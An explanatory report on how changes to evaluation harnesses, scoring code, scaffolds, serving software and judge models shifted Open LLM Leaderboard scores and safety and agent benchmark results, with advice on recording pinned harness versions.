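Hugging Face then had to run every model again. It could not rescore the old results, because the old method had produced one combined probability for each full answer, which isn't enough to calculate the probability of the letter alone. The reruns lengthened the evaluation queue so much that andysalerno (2023), in *Add column "Added on" or "Last benchmarked" with date?*, complained that the board looked stale and asked for a column with dates. The maintainers preferred to replace all the MMLU scores at once, which avoided mixing old and new scores on the board. On 14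 July 2023, they announced that every model on display now had the correct score.

"Correct" here meant that the score matched the original code's. Hugging Face had just written in its article that choosing a best method was tricky, so the maintainers had chosen a convention. It was a sensible one because it made the board comparable with most published results.

Readers learned about the change from the article and from replies in the discussion threads. The maintainers also added a column with each model's hash, which identifies the exact copy of the model but not the version of the harness. To find out when a model was evaluated, readers had to look up the date its results entered the public dataset. Someone who had copied "LLaMA-65B, MMLU 48.8%" into a paper in June could not have learned of the change from that score alone. Even knowing the stated commit of the harness was not always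 enough to reproduce a score. In the thread *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository*, a user who ran that commit on LLaMA-7B got 35.6%, where the board had shown 38.3%.

### DROP: added and removed within weeks

In the autumn of 2023, the leaderboard grew from four benchmarks to seven. A maintainer, clefourrier (2023), announced in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* that the team had run more than 2,000 models on the three new benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. In WinoGrande, the model fills a gap with one of two words. In DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs), the model reads a passage and has to write its own answer to a question that involves counting, sorting or arithmetic.

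Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP, including some that did well on everything else. Hugging Face's article *Open LLM Leaderboard* traces these low scores to two faults.

DROP's main score is F1, which measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the answer key. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's words that are in the key, recall $R$ is the share of the key's words that the model wrote, and

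$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In Hugging Face's example, the right answer is 10. The model writes "10" but then leaves a blank line and starts imitating the next worked example: "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360".

The scoring code was supposed to put all numbers into a standard form, so that 10 becomes 10.0. But it missed numbers followed by a line break instead of a plain space, as the model's 10 was. The answer key's 10 became 10.0 while the model's stayed as 10. The two answers then had no words in common, so the model got an F1 of zero for a correct answer.

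The other fault was that the harness set the serving software to stop generating at the first full stop, so a model that had answered "10" without one went on to write an invented next question. Fixing only the number format would therefore not have helped much. The code reduced the model's text to seven distinct words, of which one would now match the key, so $P=1/7$, $R=1$ and $F_1=0.25$. A model that wrote only "10" would get 1. Better models were more likely to imitate the format of the worked examples, so the stopping rule penalised them most.

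The harness also stopped at the full stop in decimal numbers, so if the answer was 12.25, it cut the model off at "12". Zeno, a team that helped analyse the outputs of five models, found that none of them got any decimal answers right.

As a quick fix, Hugging Face cut each stored output at the first line break and recomputed the scores. DROP scores then correlated well with the models' other results, which suggests that the diagnosis was right. But no new scoring rule could recover the digits after the decimal point in 12.25, because the model had never generated them.

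A proper repair needed new runs, and Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. It estimated that the whole autumn update had taken eight years of time on a single graphics processor, much of it on DROP (the original announcement had said one year). It also learned from EleutherAI's developers that the harness followed the official DROP code very strictly. The faults were therefore in the benchmark as published, and someone would have to write a new version before a rerun made sense. Hugging Face decided to remove DROP until then.

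That was probably the best option, because publishing the approximate scores would have left every decimal answer wrong, and leaving the old ones up would have misled people. In the thread *drop score unreproducable in local server*, a user trying to reproduce the DROP scores had also reported that the F1 score was 0.206 when their computer processed two questions at a time and 0.146 when it processed eight. The maintainers replied that they always used one at a time and apologised for not updating the documentation.

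Removing the DROP benchmark changed every model's average, even though nobody had rerun any model. In *Update README.md*, jaspercatapang amended the description of the model GodziLLa 2 70B to give two averages, 67.01 with DROP and 69.46 without. This model had a fairly good DROP score of 52.31, but a model that averaged 60 on the other six benchmarks and scored 8 on DROP would have gone from 52.6 to 60. Anyone who had quoted a November average had to know which benchmarks it included, and the maintainers couldn't correct every copy on other people's pages.

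GSM8K also had a bug, which made the scores of about 150 models much too low. The maintainers reran the test on those models only and planned to announce this once they had finished. Before they did, a user noticed that some scores were rising and asked why in *About GSM8K Scores*. For a while, the leaderboard showed a mix of corrected and uncorrected scores, with no notice to readers.

### Version 2 and a new scale

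In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all the benchmarks. Models had matched ordinary human performance on several of the old ones, some developers had trained on test questions or very similar material, and researchers had found errors in MMLU's answer key. Another fault in GSM8K was a rule that stopped generation at a colon, which penalised models that wrote out their reasoning. Several models from the Chinese company 01.AI had scored zero on GSM8K but later did decently on harder mathematics problems.

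The harness had also changed. Hugging Face had kept the leaderboard on one fixed version so that all models were evaluated the same way, and people who installed a newer version got different scores. Some changes in the newer versions were large. In its *Releases* notes, EleutherAI lists an update to prompts and answer parsing that raised the model Orca 2's score from 0% to 42% on one form of a reasoning benchmark. For version 2 of the leaderboard, its maintainers worked with EleutherAI to update the harness and spent a couple of weeks checking the tasks and models' outputs by hand.

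The new board used six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder revision of MMLU with up to ten options per question
- GPQA, science questions at doctoral level
- MuSR, long reasoning puzzles such as murder mysteries
- the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics
- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format
- BIG-Bench Hard, 23 reasoning and language tasks

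Hugging Face could not convert the old scores because the questions were different, so it moved them to an archive and restarted the leaderboard with a selection of prominent models. Readers could find the archive through the announcement and the documentation, but the user who started the thread *Archive of the last leaderboard* had relied heavily on the old board and thought Hugging Face had deleted it.

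The maintainers also changed the scale. A model that guesses at random gets 50% on a test with two options per question and about 0% on a test where it has to write the answer. Averaging the two gives the model credit for guessing. Version 2 therefore converted each raw score $s$ using the score $c$ that guessing would earn:

$$n=\frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

Hugging Face displayed the result as a percentage, with 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect score. Any model that did worse than guessing also got 0.

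The conversion can change the order of models. Hugging Face gives an example with two tests, one with two options per question and one with written answers. Model A gets 52 on the first and 0 on the second, and model B gets 40 and 10. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. After the conversion, A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40 becomes 0, while the written test scores stay the same. B then has the higher average, 5 to 2. That seems fairer, since A's whole advantage came from a test on which both models were more or less guessing.

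The conversion also enlarges differences between scores. One raw point becomes $1/(1-c)$ converted points, or 2 with two options, 1.33 with four and 1.11 with ten. Hugging Face reported that the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B scored 15 points lower on GPQA than the base model. GPQA has four options per question, so the difference in raw accuracy is about 11 points.

### Readers who tried to recover a raw score

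Some benchmarks, such as MuSR, consist of several subtasks with different numbers of options. MuSR's murder mysteries have two options, object placement has five and team allocation has three. Ilyasch2 had tried various formulas for MuSR and failed to reproduce the displayed score. In *Raw results to normalized results*, a maintainer explained to Ilyasch2 that for such benchmarks the leaderboard normalized each subtask's score separately and then averaged the results.

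The order of these steps affects the score. Suppose a model gets 60% on the mysteries, 30% on object placement and 30% on team allocation. These become 20, 12.5 and 0, because 30% on a three-option test is below chance, and the average is 10.8. Averaging the raw scores first and then converting the result gives 8.5. Two models with the same raw average on MuSR can therefore have different scores on the leaderboard, and a reader needs the subtask scores to convert one number to the other.

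Other users did not realise at first that the displayed score had been converted. In the thread *The results of BBH are inconsistant with official result of Qwen2*, peels7877 asked why Qwen2-72B's developer reported a score of 82.4 on BIG-Bench Hard while the leaderboard showed 57.48, with a raw score of 0.70. A maintainer pointed out that these leaderboard figures were for the instruction-following version of the model. The base model had a raw score of 0.66 and a displayed score of 51.86.

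The conversion accounts for about 14 of the roughly 30 points in the base model's gap, lowering its score from 66 to 51.86. The other 16 points, from 82.4 to 66, must come from differences in how the two organisations ran the test. The maintainer suggested the choice of subtasks, the scoring metric and the prompts as possible causes of the gap, but didn't mention the conversion. As a check, both pairs of numbers fit the conversion formula with a chance level of about 29%, which is reasonable for a benchmark whose subtasks offer different numbers of options.

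The published rules did not fully specify how the scores were calculated. In *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, schnell18, a researcher who wanted to compare a new method with the leaderboard's results, applied the documented procedure to the stored raw results for Llama 2 7B. Only two of the six scores matched the leaderboard's. For IFEval, the raw results contained two accuracies, 18.48% and 31.89%, while the leaderboard showed 25.19. Another user guessed that the leaderboard averaged the two, which does give 25.19. For MMLU-Pro, schnell18 got 18.61 while the leaderboard showed 9.57, because schnell18's program had left out the correction for guessing. With ten options, the corrected score is $(0.1861-0.1)/0.9$, or 9.57%.

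But not every MMLU-Pro question has ten options. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, ekurtic looked at the dataset and found that about 17% of the questions have between three and nine. Guessing therefore scores more than 10% on the test, so the board gave every model slightly too much credit. The maintainers agreed and said they could correct this in the next release. When ekurtic offered to write the correction, they replied that the code was private for the time being. They later closed the discussion because nobody had added to it.

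An error like this hardly affects the ranking on MMLU-Pro, since it shifts all models' scores in a similar way. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether a weak model does better than chance. The archive kept the old raw scores, as a maintainer confirmed to Abulaphia in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?*. A score of 40 in the archive was therefore not equivalent to a 40 on the new board, even apart from the change of benchmarks.

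### Correct mathematics in the wrong format

The mathematics test in version 2 had 1,324 problems. A model had to end its answer in the form "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The harness extracted the text in place of [ANSWER], converted it into a mathematical expression with a program called SymPy, and compared it with the answer key.

In October 2024, ChuckMcSneed reported in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* that Alibaba's model had a suspiciously low score. A maintainer replied that the model had not followed the required format, and that the leaderboard didn't count such answers even if they were mathematically correct. The worked examples showed the format, and the rule came from an earlier published implementation of the benchmark. At this point, the maintainers considered the low score valid.

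Four months later, Hugging Face had changed its mind. In *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), it called the old evaluation broken and replaced the scoring code with Math-Verify, a more flexible program of its own. The old code couldn't find answers that a model introduced with unexpected wording or put in a box, as mathematicians often do. It couldn't read some of the answers it found, such as intervals, matrices and "100%". It also sometimes failed to recognise that two expressions were equal, such as 1/3 and 0.333333.

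Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted to version 2. On average, a model solved 61 more problems and gained 4.66 points, but the gains were very uneven. Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled their scores. DeepSeek's models almost tripled theirs, mainly because they put their answers in boxes. Some models gained nearly 90 points on algebra problems. The top 20 for mathematics changed almost completely. In the overall ranking, the first four places stayed the same, but many models further down rose by 200 places or more.

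All of this came from replacing three lines of code. The questions stayed the same, so the maintainers could have rescored the stored answers if they had kept them in full. Hugging Face did not say whether it rescored them or had the models generate new ones. Small score changes are therefore harder to interpret, because new answers would differ a little by chance.

The old score was a fair measure of whether a model could both solve a problem and copy a format from five examples, which matters for some uses. But it was a poor measure of mathematical ability alone, which the benchmark's name led people to expect. The scoring code enforced the format rule as intended, but its failure to match 1/3 with 0.333333 was a defect. Hugging Face fixed both problems at once and reported one combined effect, so a reader can't tell how much of the 4.66 points came from each.

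The new program, Math-Verify, also needed checking. In the article's list of examples, one model's boxed answer is 41, and the Math-Verify column shows 4. That may be a misprint, but if the program drops a digit, it could mark a correct answer wrong or a wrong one right.

### Retirement

The corrected leaderboard lasted about a month. On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw described it as completed and retired in a post on Hugging Face's site, and recommended several others maintained by different groups. Hugging Face's evaluation team now lists the leaderboard among archived projects on its *OpenEvals* page and reports that it evaluated more than 11,000 models.

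One user replied angrily that people who train their own models had lost the only place to compare them with everyone else's. The recommended leaderboards didn't replace it because they covered other things, such as human preferences or tool use. Anyone who still wants a comparable score for a new model has to run the old version of the harness themselves and then apply the conversion, including its undocumented steps.

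The stored results remain available and are still useful for comparing models from the same version of the board, as long as the reader knows about the faults the maintainers found. Nobody is maintaining the scores now, so a newly discovered fault is less likely to lead to a rerun. The old scores still appear in papers and on model pages, with whatever labels their authors gave them at the time.

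## How far harness changes move safety and agent results

The Open LLM Leaderboard measured general knowledge and reasoning. Researchers have since measured how harness choices affect tests of bias, truthfulness, refusal and agent performance. Changing the scaffold or the code that parses a model's answers shifts scores the most, often by more than 10 percentage points and occasionally by more than 40. Changing the serving software usually shifts the average score less, though it can alter many individual answers.

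Most of these studies compare different setups in use at the same time, whereas an ordinary update changes only a few parts of one setup. There is less direct evidence about successive versions of the same harness.

### Three models under 48 configurations

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) on five benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, and ToxiGen covers implicit hate speech. XSTest measures exaggerated refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous.

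The study varied the prompt template (four versions), the number of worked examples (zero, three or five), the randomness of sampling (three settings) and the scoring method (generated text or likelihood). Scoring generated text works with every sampling setting, giving 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations. Likelihood scoring involves no sampling, so it adds only 4 × 3 = 12, for a total of 48 per benchmark. The exception is CrowS-Pairs, which allows only likelihood scoring and so has 12. Across three models and five benchmarks, this gives 612 cells, each being one model's score on one benchmark under one configuration.

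Qwen's score ranged from 14.0% to 69.3% on the same 295 TruthfulQA questions. Changing only the scoring method moved its score by up to 46.8 points.

Li and colleagues also wanted to know whether the configuration could change which of two models came out ahead. Let $N_+$ be the number of configurations in which model A beats model B, $N_-$ the number in which B beats A, and $|C|$ the total number of configurations. They define the rank-flip rate as

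$$\rho_{\text{flip}}=\frac{\min(N_+,N_-)}{|C|}$$

When comparing two models, the share of configurations that go against the majority is 0 if one model never beats the other, and it cannot exceed 0.5. For one pair of models on TruthfulQA it was 0.479, so 23 of the 48 configurations favoured one model and at most 25 favoured the other. On XSTest, an evaluator could put the three models in any of the six possible orders by choosing a configuration. Without the most random sampling setting, five orders were still possible.

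The rate doesn't account for the size of a lead, so a one-question lead counts as much as a 50-question lead. If two models are about equally good, small score differences can push the rate towards 0.5. A high rate shows that a ranking is unreliable, but only the range of scores shows how strongly the configuration affected each model.

These models are small, and scores did not consistently vary less between configurations with larger ones. Li and colleagues repeated four of the configurations with Qwen and Yi models of 32 and 34 billion parameters. With the larger models, the gap between the highest and lowest XSTest scores shrank from 34.6 points to 6.8 for Qwen and from 13.9 to 2.0 for Yi. On TruthfulQA, the gap grew from 49.4 points to 63.1 for Qwen and from 21.7 to 27.5 for Yi. Li and colleagues did not test frontier models or dangerous capabilities.

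### When two configurations disagree about a pass

Many safety decisions depend on whether a score passes a threshold, so Li and colleagues also calculate a compliance flip rate, the share of configuration pairs in which the model passes under one configuration and fails under the other.

Suppose that $k$ of $n$ configurations give a pass. Each of these disagrees with each of the $n-k$ that give a fail, so there are $k(n-k)$ disagreeing pairs out of $n(n-1)/2$. Writing $p=k/n$ for the share that pass, the rate is

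$$\text{CFR}=\frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)/2}=\frac{2n}{n-1}\,p(1-p)$$

With a pass mark of 50% on TruthfulQA, Mistral passed under 24 of the 48 configurations and failed under the other 24. Two evaluators who picked different configurations at random would disagree about whether Mistral passed 51.1% of the time (24 × 24 = 576 of 1,128 possible pairs).

That is the highest rate 48 configurations can produce, and the rate depends heavily on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 70%, Mistral's rate on TruthfulQA falls to zero because every configuration fails, the best scoring 69.5%. On BBQ with a pass mark of 50%, the rate was 12.0%, which corresponds to three configurations disagreeing with the other 45. Li and colleagues chose these pass marks for illustration, and no regulator or developer uses them. Still, the calculation shows why a developer should worry more about a harness change when a model's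 score is near the pass mark.

### One model in three packages

All 612 cells came from one harness that Li and colleagues wrote. In a separate comparison, they ran Qwen2.5-7B through three widely used packages with nominally the same settings. On TruthfulQA, the model scored 46.0% in EleutherAI's harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a range of 21.7 points. On BBQ, which only two of the packages offered, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in *Inspect*, a difference of 22.7 points.

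Li and colleagues caution that the packages score different things. On TruthfulQA, EleutherAI's harness compares the probabilities of the full answers, while *Inspect* compares the probabilities of the answer letters. The two methods behind the MMLU discrepancy on the Open LLM Leaderboard differed in a similar way. HELM joins each answer to the question and ranks the combinations. Each package also drew its own 300 questions, so the questions may have differed. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap came from the prompt, the scoring or the questions.

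An evaluator who replaces one package with another could see a shift of this size even after copying every setting. But the figures are weak evidence of what happens when an evaluator upgrades to the next release of the same package.

### Agent scaffolds

To separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model, Zhang and colleagues ran three models under three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software projects. Every run was limited to 50 steps. The minimal scaffold neither condensed the history nor retried failed tool calls. The improved scaffold did both and described its tools more briefly. The full scaffold also checked the agent's work at each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

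The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold moved GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5. Changing the model under a fixed scaffold moved the score by only 2.5 to 5 points. Each model came first under one scaffold. Zhang and colleagues compared every pair of models under every pair of scaffolds, and the order reversed in six of nine cases, the most possible with three models and three scaffolds.

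Some of these reversals rest on very small margins. Under the improved scaffold, Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 by one success in 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues also chose models that were close together on a public leaderboard and scaffolds that differed a lot, which makes the scaffold look more important relative to the model. But the 13-point gain does not depend on how similar the models were, and it would be large enough to matter in many safety evaluations.

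Public leaderboards show even larger gaps. Zhang and colleagues cite *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran models on a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified with both SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for software tasks, and a general-purpose scaffold. Switching from SWE-Agent to the general scaffold lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34%, GPT-5's at medium reasoning effort from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's by nearly 48 points. The scaffolds differ in too many ways to attribute the gaps to one component.

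The effect may be smaller for some stronger models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent research, collects results on the full 500-task benchmark. GPT-4o solved 23.2% of tasks with SWE-agent and 38.8% with another scaffold, Agentless. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% with a very simple scaffold and 63.7% with its developer's own. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% and 76.2% in the same kind of comparison. According to the survey, reasoning settings and numbers of retries do not always match between such results. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, also thinks scaffolds matter most for weaker models, but it reports differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

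None of these experiments measured a dangerous capability, but hacking tests also require an agent to run commands, read errors and try again, so they are probably sensitive to the same parts of the scaffold. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and a leading product, such as Claude Code, for measuring the best a model can do. A developer who wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs that best-case result, which can become outdated when someone releases a better scaffold.

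### Prompts and tool-call parsers

Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)*, measured the effect of updating one prompt. Agents in their benchmark answer questions about land and the environment with a fixed set of 16 tools. When they replaced version 2 of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each task) with version 3, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 25.8% to 48.4% (from 24 to 45 of the 93 main tasks), and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 30.1% to 41.9%.

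Each of these comparisons was run only once, with random sampling. Repeated runs of other models under a single prompt typically varied by a few points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of a 22.6-point gain. The two models also gained very different amounts, so an evaluator couldn't correct old scores by adding the same number to each.

Prompts can matter much less on simple question-and-answer tests than on agent tests. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. A plausible reason for the contrast is that an agent's prompt also affects which tools the model uses and when it stops.

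A harness's parser has to recognise which parts of a model's output are tool calls. Google's Gemma-3-27B wrote its calls in a code block, a format that Diaz-Ireland and colleagues' harness did not accept. The harness therefore found no tool call in 96% of Gemma's runs, and the model scored 5.7%. When they extended the parser, the share of runs without a tool call fell to 68% and the score rose to 15.8%. Gemma was still the weakest of the nine models, but the original score had understated its success rate with these tools by almost two thirds.

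Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have a similar problem, which was flagged but not corrected. The model completed only 30.1% of the tasks yet earned 85% partial credit, so it passed most of the individual checks. An evaluator who sees such a gap should read some transcripts before concluding the model is incapable.

### Serving software and model providers

The software that loads a model and generates its text can change a score even when the prompt and scoring rule stay the same. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of about 1 billion parameters in five common frameworks on six benchmarks of factual knowledge and social bias. The reference was Hugging Face's basic software.

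One set of runs turned off random sampling, so each model always chose its most probable next token. Llama's scores still differed from the reference by an average of 5.5 points in Ollama and 4.9 in LangChain, while Gemma's average difference was at most 1 point in every framework. Qwen's scores were close to the reference in most frameworks but differed by 2.5 points in vLLM, which barely affected Llama's or Gemma's scores. Testing a new framework with one model therefore doesn't show that it is safe to use with another model.

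Average scores did not show many of the changes to individual answers. If a model gets 20 of 100 questions newly wrong under a framework and 18 newly right, its score falls by only 2 points, although 38 verdicts have changed. Across all the settings that Masoudian and colleagues tried, up to 48% of Llama's verdicts on StereoSet, a bias benchmark, differed from the reference, as did up to 40% on TruthfulQA. Such changes matter to evaluators who read individual failures to work out what a model might do.

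Default settings added to the differences. Unless the user set a limit, vLLM stopped after 16 tokens and Hugging Face's software after 20, while Ollama had no limit. A model that reasons before answering may not reach its answer in 16 tokens. Masoudian and colleagues attribute about 39% of the variance between frameworks under default settings to the frameworks themselves and the rest to sampling and differing defaults, a split they describe as approximate. An evaluator can remove much, but not all, of the variation by specifying every setting. The models in the study are far smaller than those in most safety evaluations.

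The precision of a model's weights can also change its scores. Li and colleagues compared 54 pairs of scores from the same models with weights stored at 4-bit and 16-bit precision. The median difference was 1.7 points, but Yi's score on one XSTest configuration fell from 70.5% at 4-bit to 49.8% at 16-bit.

When another company serves the model, connection faults can lower the score. Epoch AI tested several open models through different providers and found that some providers returned empty or cut-off responses and some rejected requests because of rate limits. Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers to show their effect, though it normally resolves them before publishing a score. In one case, an intermediary failed to pass the reasoning-effort setting to Amazon Bedrock, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. A record of only the requested settings would not have revealed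 this fault.

### Replaced judges

*CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026) reran three benchmarks that test how language models respond to people seeking mental-health support. For one of them, MentalChat16K, the companies had withdrawn the original judge models, so the study replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4.1 and Gemini Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had the new judges grade the same responses.

Both replacement judges gave lower scores on nearly every measure. Scores fell most for empathy, active listening and attention to the person's whole situation, while those for safety and open-mindedness changed less. Someone who compared new models scored by a new judge with old models scored by the old judge could wrongly conclude that newer models had become less empathetic.

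Rankings were more stable. When Sprigler and colleagues applied all three benchmarks' judges and criteria to the same sets of responses, the best and worst models mostly stayed in place. A new judge can therefore be good enough to compare models it has graded itself, even if its scores can't be compared with the old ones.

Two judges can rank models in the same order and still disagree about which ones meet a fixed pass mark. In another comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 graded responses using the same criteria and 10-point scale. For responses written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average safety score was 9.92 from Gemini and 9.78 from Llama. For responses from Samantha-V1.11, a much weaker model, Gemini's average was 4.39 and Llama's was 8.86. With a pass mark of 7, Samantha would fail under Gemini and pass under Llama. Checking a new judge only on good responses would have missed this disagreement.

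### Successive versions of the same harness

The most detailed before-and-after evidence comes from Li and colleagues' audit of their own harness. They found eight faults in version 2.2, corrected them in version 3.0 and compared the two versions' scores for all 612 cells.

The most serious fault affected long prompts. The harness cut any prompt longer than 2,048 tokens from the end. In a prompt with several worked examples, the test question came last, so the model sometimes received the examples without the question. The harness still scored whatever the model generated. Version 3.0 cuts from the beginning instead, which loses some of the examples but keeps the question. The average time per configuration rose from about 180 to 430 seconds because the model was now processing the intended prompts.

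On average, the fixes lowered Mistral's scores by 1.0 point and Qwen's by 0.6, and raised Yi's by 3.5. The mean change over all the cells was a rise of about 0.6 points, so an evaluator who checked only that average would have missed the fault's effect. One cell changed by 50.6 points, and the largest changes were mostly in configurations with five worked examples or a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

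Another of the eight faults reversed the direction of the stereotype in 84% of the CrowS-Pairs items. This didn't change the main result, because the reported score measured only the size of a model's bias. Anyone who had used the same data to determine which stereotype a model preferred would have got many answers backwards.

Release notes for widely used harnesses also record large shifts. EleutherAI's notes say that a change to how its harness extracts answers in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, raised the score on the English version from 0% to 50%. A score of zero is conspicuous enough for someone to investigate, but the score would have looked ordinary if the old parser had missed only a fifth of the correct answers.

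Most release notes don't give figures for how much a change moved scores. In its May 2026 release, EleutherAI (2026) corrected a "greedy" text pattern in IFEval, a benchmark of formatting instructions. A greedy pattern matches as much text as it can, so one meant to remove several marked passages can also remove everything between them. The notes identify the faulty check but don't give the number of models whose scores changed or the size of the changes.

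Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tests for the UK AI Security Institute's harness, uses version labels to warn users when scores may have changed. Under the scheme in its *Task Versioning*, each test has a version such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change may make results incomparable with earlier ones, and the letter changes when users have to call the test differently.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives the example of MLE-Bench, which tests agents on machine-learning engineering. Its version went from 3-A to 4-B within a week in February 2026, when the maintainers raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes and made processor and memory limits adjustable. An agent that used to run out of time might now finish, but measuring how often that happens requires running the same model under both versions.

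### Errors that make a model look safer

A harness fault that lowers scores can make a model look safer or less safe, depending on the test. The model looks safer if the test measures a dangerous capability, such as hacking, but less safe if the test counts how often the model refuses harmful requests.

A developer who underestimates a model's hacking ability may release it without the safeguards it needs. One who underestimates its tendency to refuse may delay the release or train the model to refuse more, which could make it less useful. Both mistakes are harmful, but the first exposes other people to a danger the developer believes it has ruled out.

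The effect also depends on how the harness handles errors. The following hypothetical cases assume a hacking test scored by the number of tasks solved and a refusal test scored by the number of harmful requests refused.

| Fault | Hacking test | Refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| The parser misses valid tool calls | Looks safer | No effect if the test uses no tools |
| The harness counts an empty reply as a failure | Looks safer | Looks less safe |
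| The harness counts an empty reply as a refusal | Looks safer | Looks safer |
| The sandbox contains the solutions | Looks more dangerous | No effect |
| The judge overlooks politely worded refusals | No effect if a program checks the solution | Looks less safe |

Faults in capability tests probably lower scores more often than they raise them. An agent has to read the task, call its tools correctly, receive their output and submit an answer in time, and a fault at any step can turn a success into a failure. Raising a score usually takes a more specific fault, such as a leaked solution or a scoring rule that accepts wrong answers. The MGSM and Gemma faults both hid correct work. Li and colleagues' audit found an exception, where scores without worked examples fell by an average of 1.2 points after the fixes, so the old version had slightly overstated them.

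A developer hoping for a low score also has less reason to question one. Crashes and implausibly high scores tend to attract attention, but a low score on a hacking test looks much the same whether the model lacks the skill or the harness discarded its commands. Evaluators can check the logs for warning signs, such as runs with no recognised tool calls, answers that stop mid-sentence, or a model that passes most individual checks but almost no tasks.

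## Pinning a harness version and the limits of doing so

Version pinning means fixing the code, data, settings and dependencies of a run and recording them precisely enough that someone else can identify them and, if they still exist, reuse them. It is meant to let an evaluator who doubts a score find out exactly which code, prompt and settings produced it, sometimes a year or more after the run.

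### What a pinned record contains

Many names in software refer to different things over time. On Hugging Face, "main" normally means the latest copy of a model or dataset, so a record that lists only "main" as the version becomes ambiguous once somebody uploads a correction. An example in *Entry Points*, a page of documentation for EleutherAI's harness, loads a model from "main". Hashes avoid this problem because changing a single character of a file changes its hash. Git uses hashes to label commits, but a program can compute one from any file.

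A record for the invented hacking test might look like this (real hashes are longer).

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | 14 May 2026, run 0412 |
| Harness | Commit 7c1e09d, no uncommitted edits |
| Task | hacking-100, version 3-A |
| Dataset | Revision 51be2f0 |
| Prompt and scaffold | Full text stored, hash a90c4d1; limit of 50 steps |
| Scorer | Solution checker from the same commit; judge for refusals |
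| Packages | List of 143 exact versions, hash 08fe7b2 |
| Container image | Hash d2f46aa |
| Serving software | vLLM 0.11.2 |
| Hardware and precision | Eight H100 processors, 16-bit weights |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, at most 32,000 tokens per reply, one attempt per task |
| Tested model | Weights with hash e6610bc |
| Judge model | Provider's version dated 2 March 2026, called on 14 May 2026 |
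| Result | 15 of 100; raw outputs stored, hash 3b97d05 |

The package list also has to cover the dependencies' own dependencies. The container image is the set of files and programs each sandbox starts from. In a hacking test, it includes the software the model has to attack, so changing the image can change the task.

The record identifies the tested model more precisely than it identifies the judge, because the developer has the tested model's weights and can compute a hash from them. The judge runs on another company's computers, so the developer can record only the name the provider gives it and the date.

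Few published results come with this much detail. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common file format for evaluation results and has collected more than 200,000 of them. The format requires only a few fields, because a strict one would have excluded most existing results, and it marks unknown settings as unknown instead of filling in defaults. Each run gets its own identifier, because two runs with the same listed settings may still differ in something nobody listed. Nobody can edit a record after it is accepted, and corrections are added separately. The collection therefore keeps both of LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores, 63.7% and 48.8%, with the information that explains the difference.

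### What the tools store by themselves

EleutherAI's harness includes in its results the commit hash, date, random seeds, batch size and details of the computer's software. When a programmer calls its main function, it also keeps every item and model output by default. One results file on Hugging Face, *results test*, also has fields for task versions, a hash for each task, and a hash of the chat template, the text that marks where the user's and the model's turns begin.

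The dataset is less well covered. EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* lists a setting for the dataset's name but no separate one for its revision, which a user has to pass as an extra argument to the program that loads the data. In the logs of *Inspect*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the dataset entry gives the name, location and item identifiers, but no revision or hash. This hardly matters for a question-and-answer test, because the log also contains every question and answer key. For an agent test, the log lists the names of the files copied into the sandbox but not their contents, so an edit to one of those files might not show up in the log.

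*Inspect* also logs any changes to the settings during the run, such as a longer time limit, and any fallbacks, where a different model answered in place of the one requested. A list of starting settings would miss both. An evaluator who overlooked fallbacks could credit one model with another's answers.

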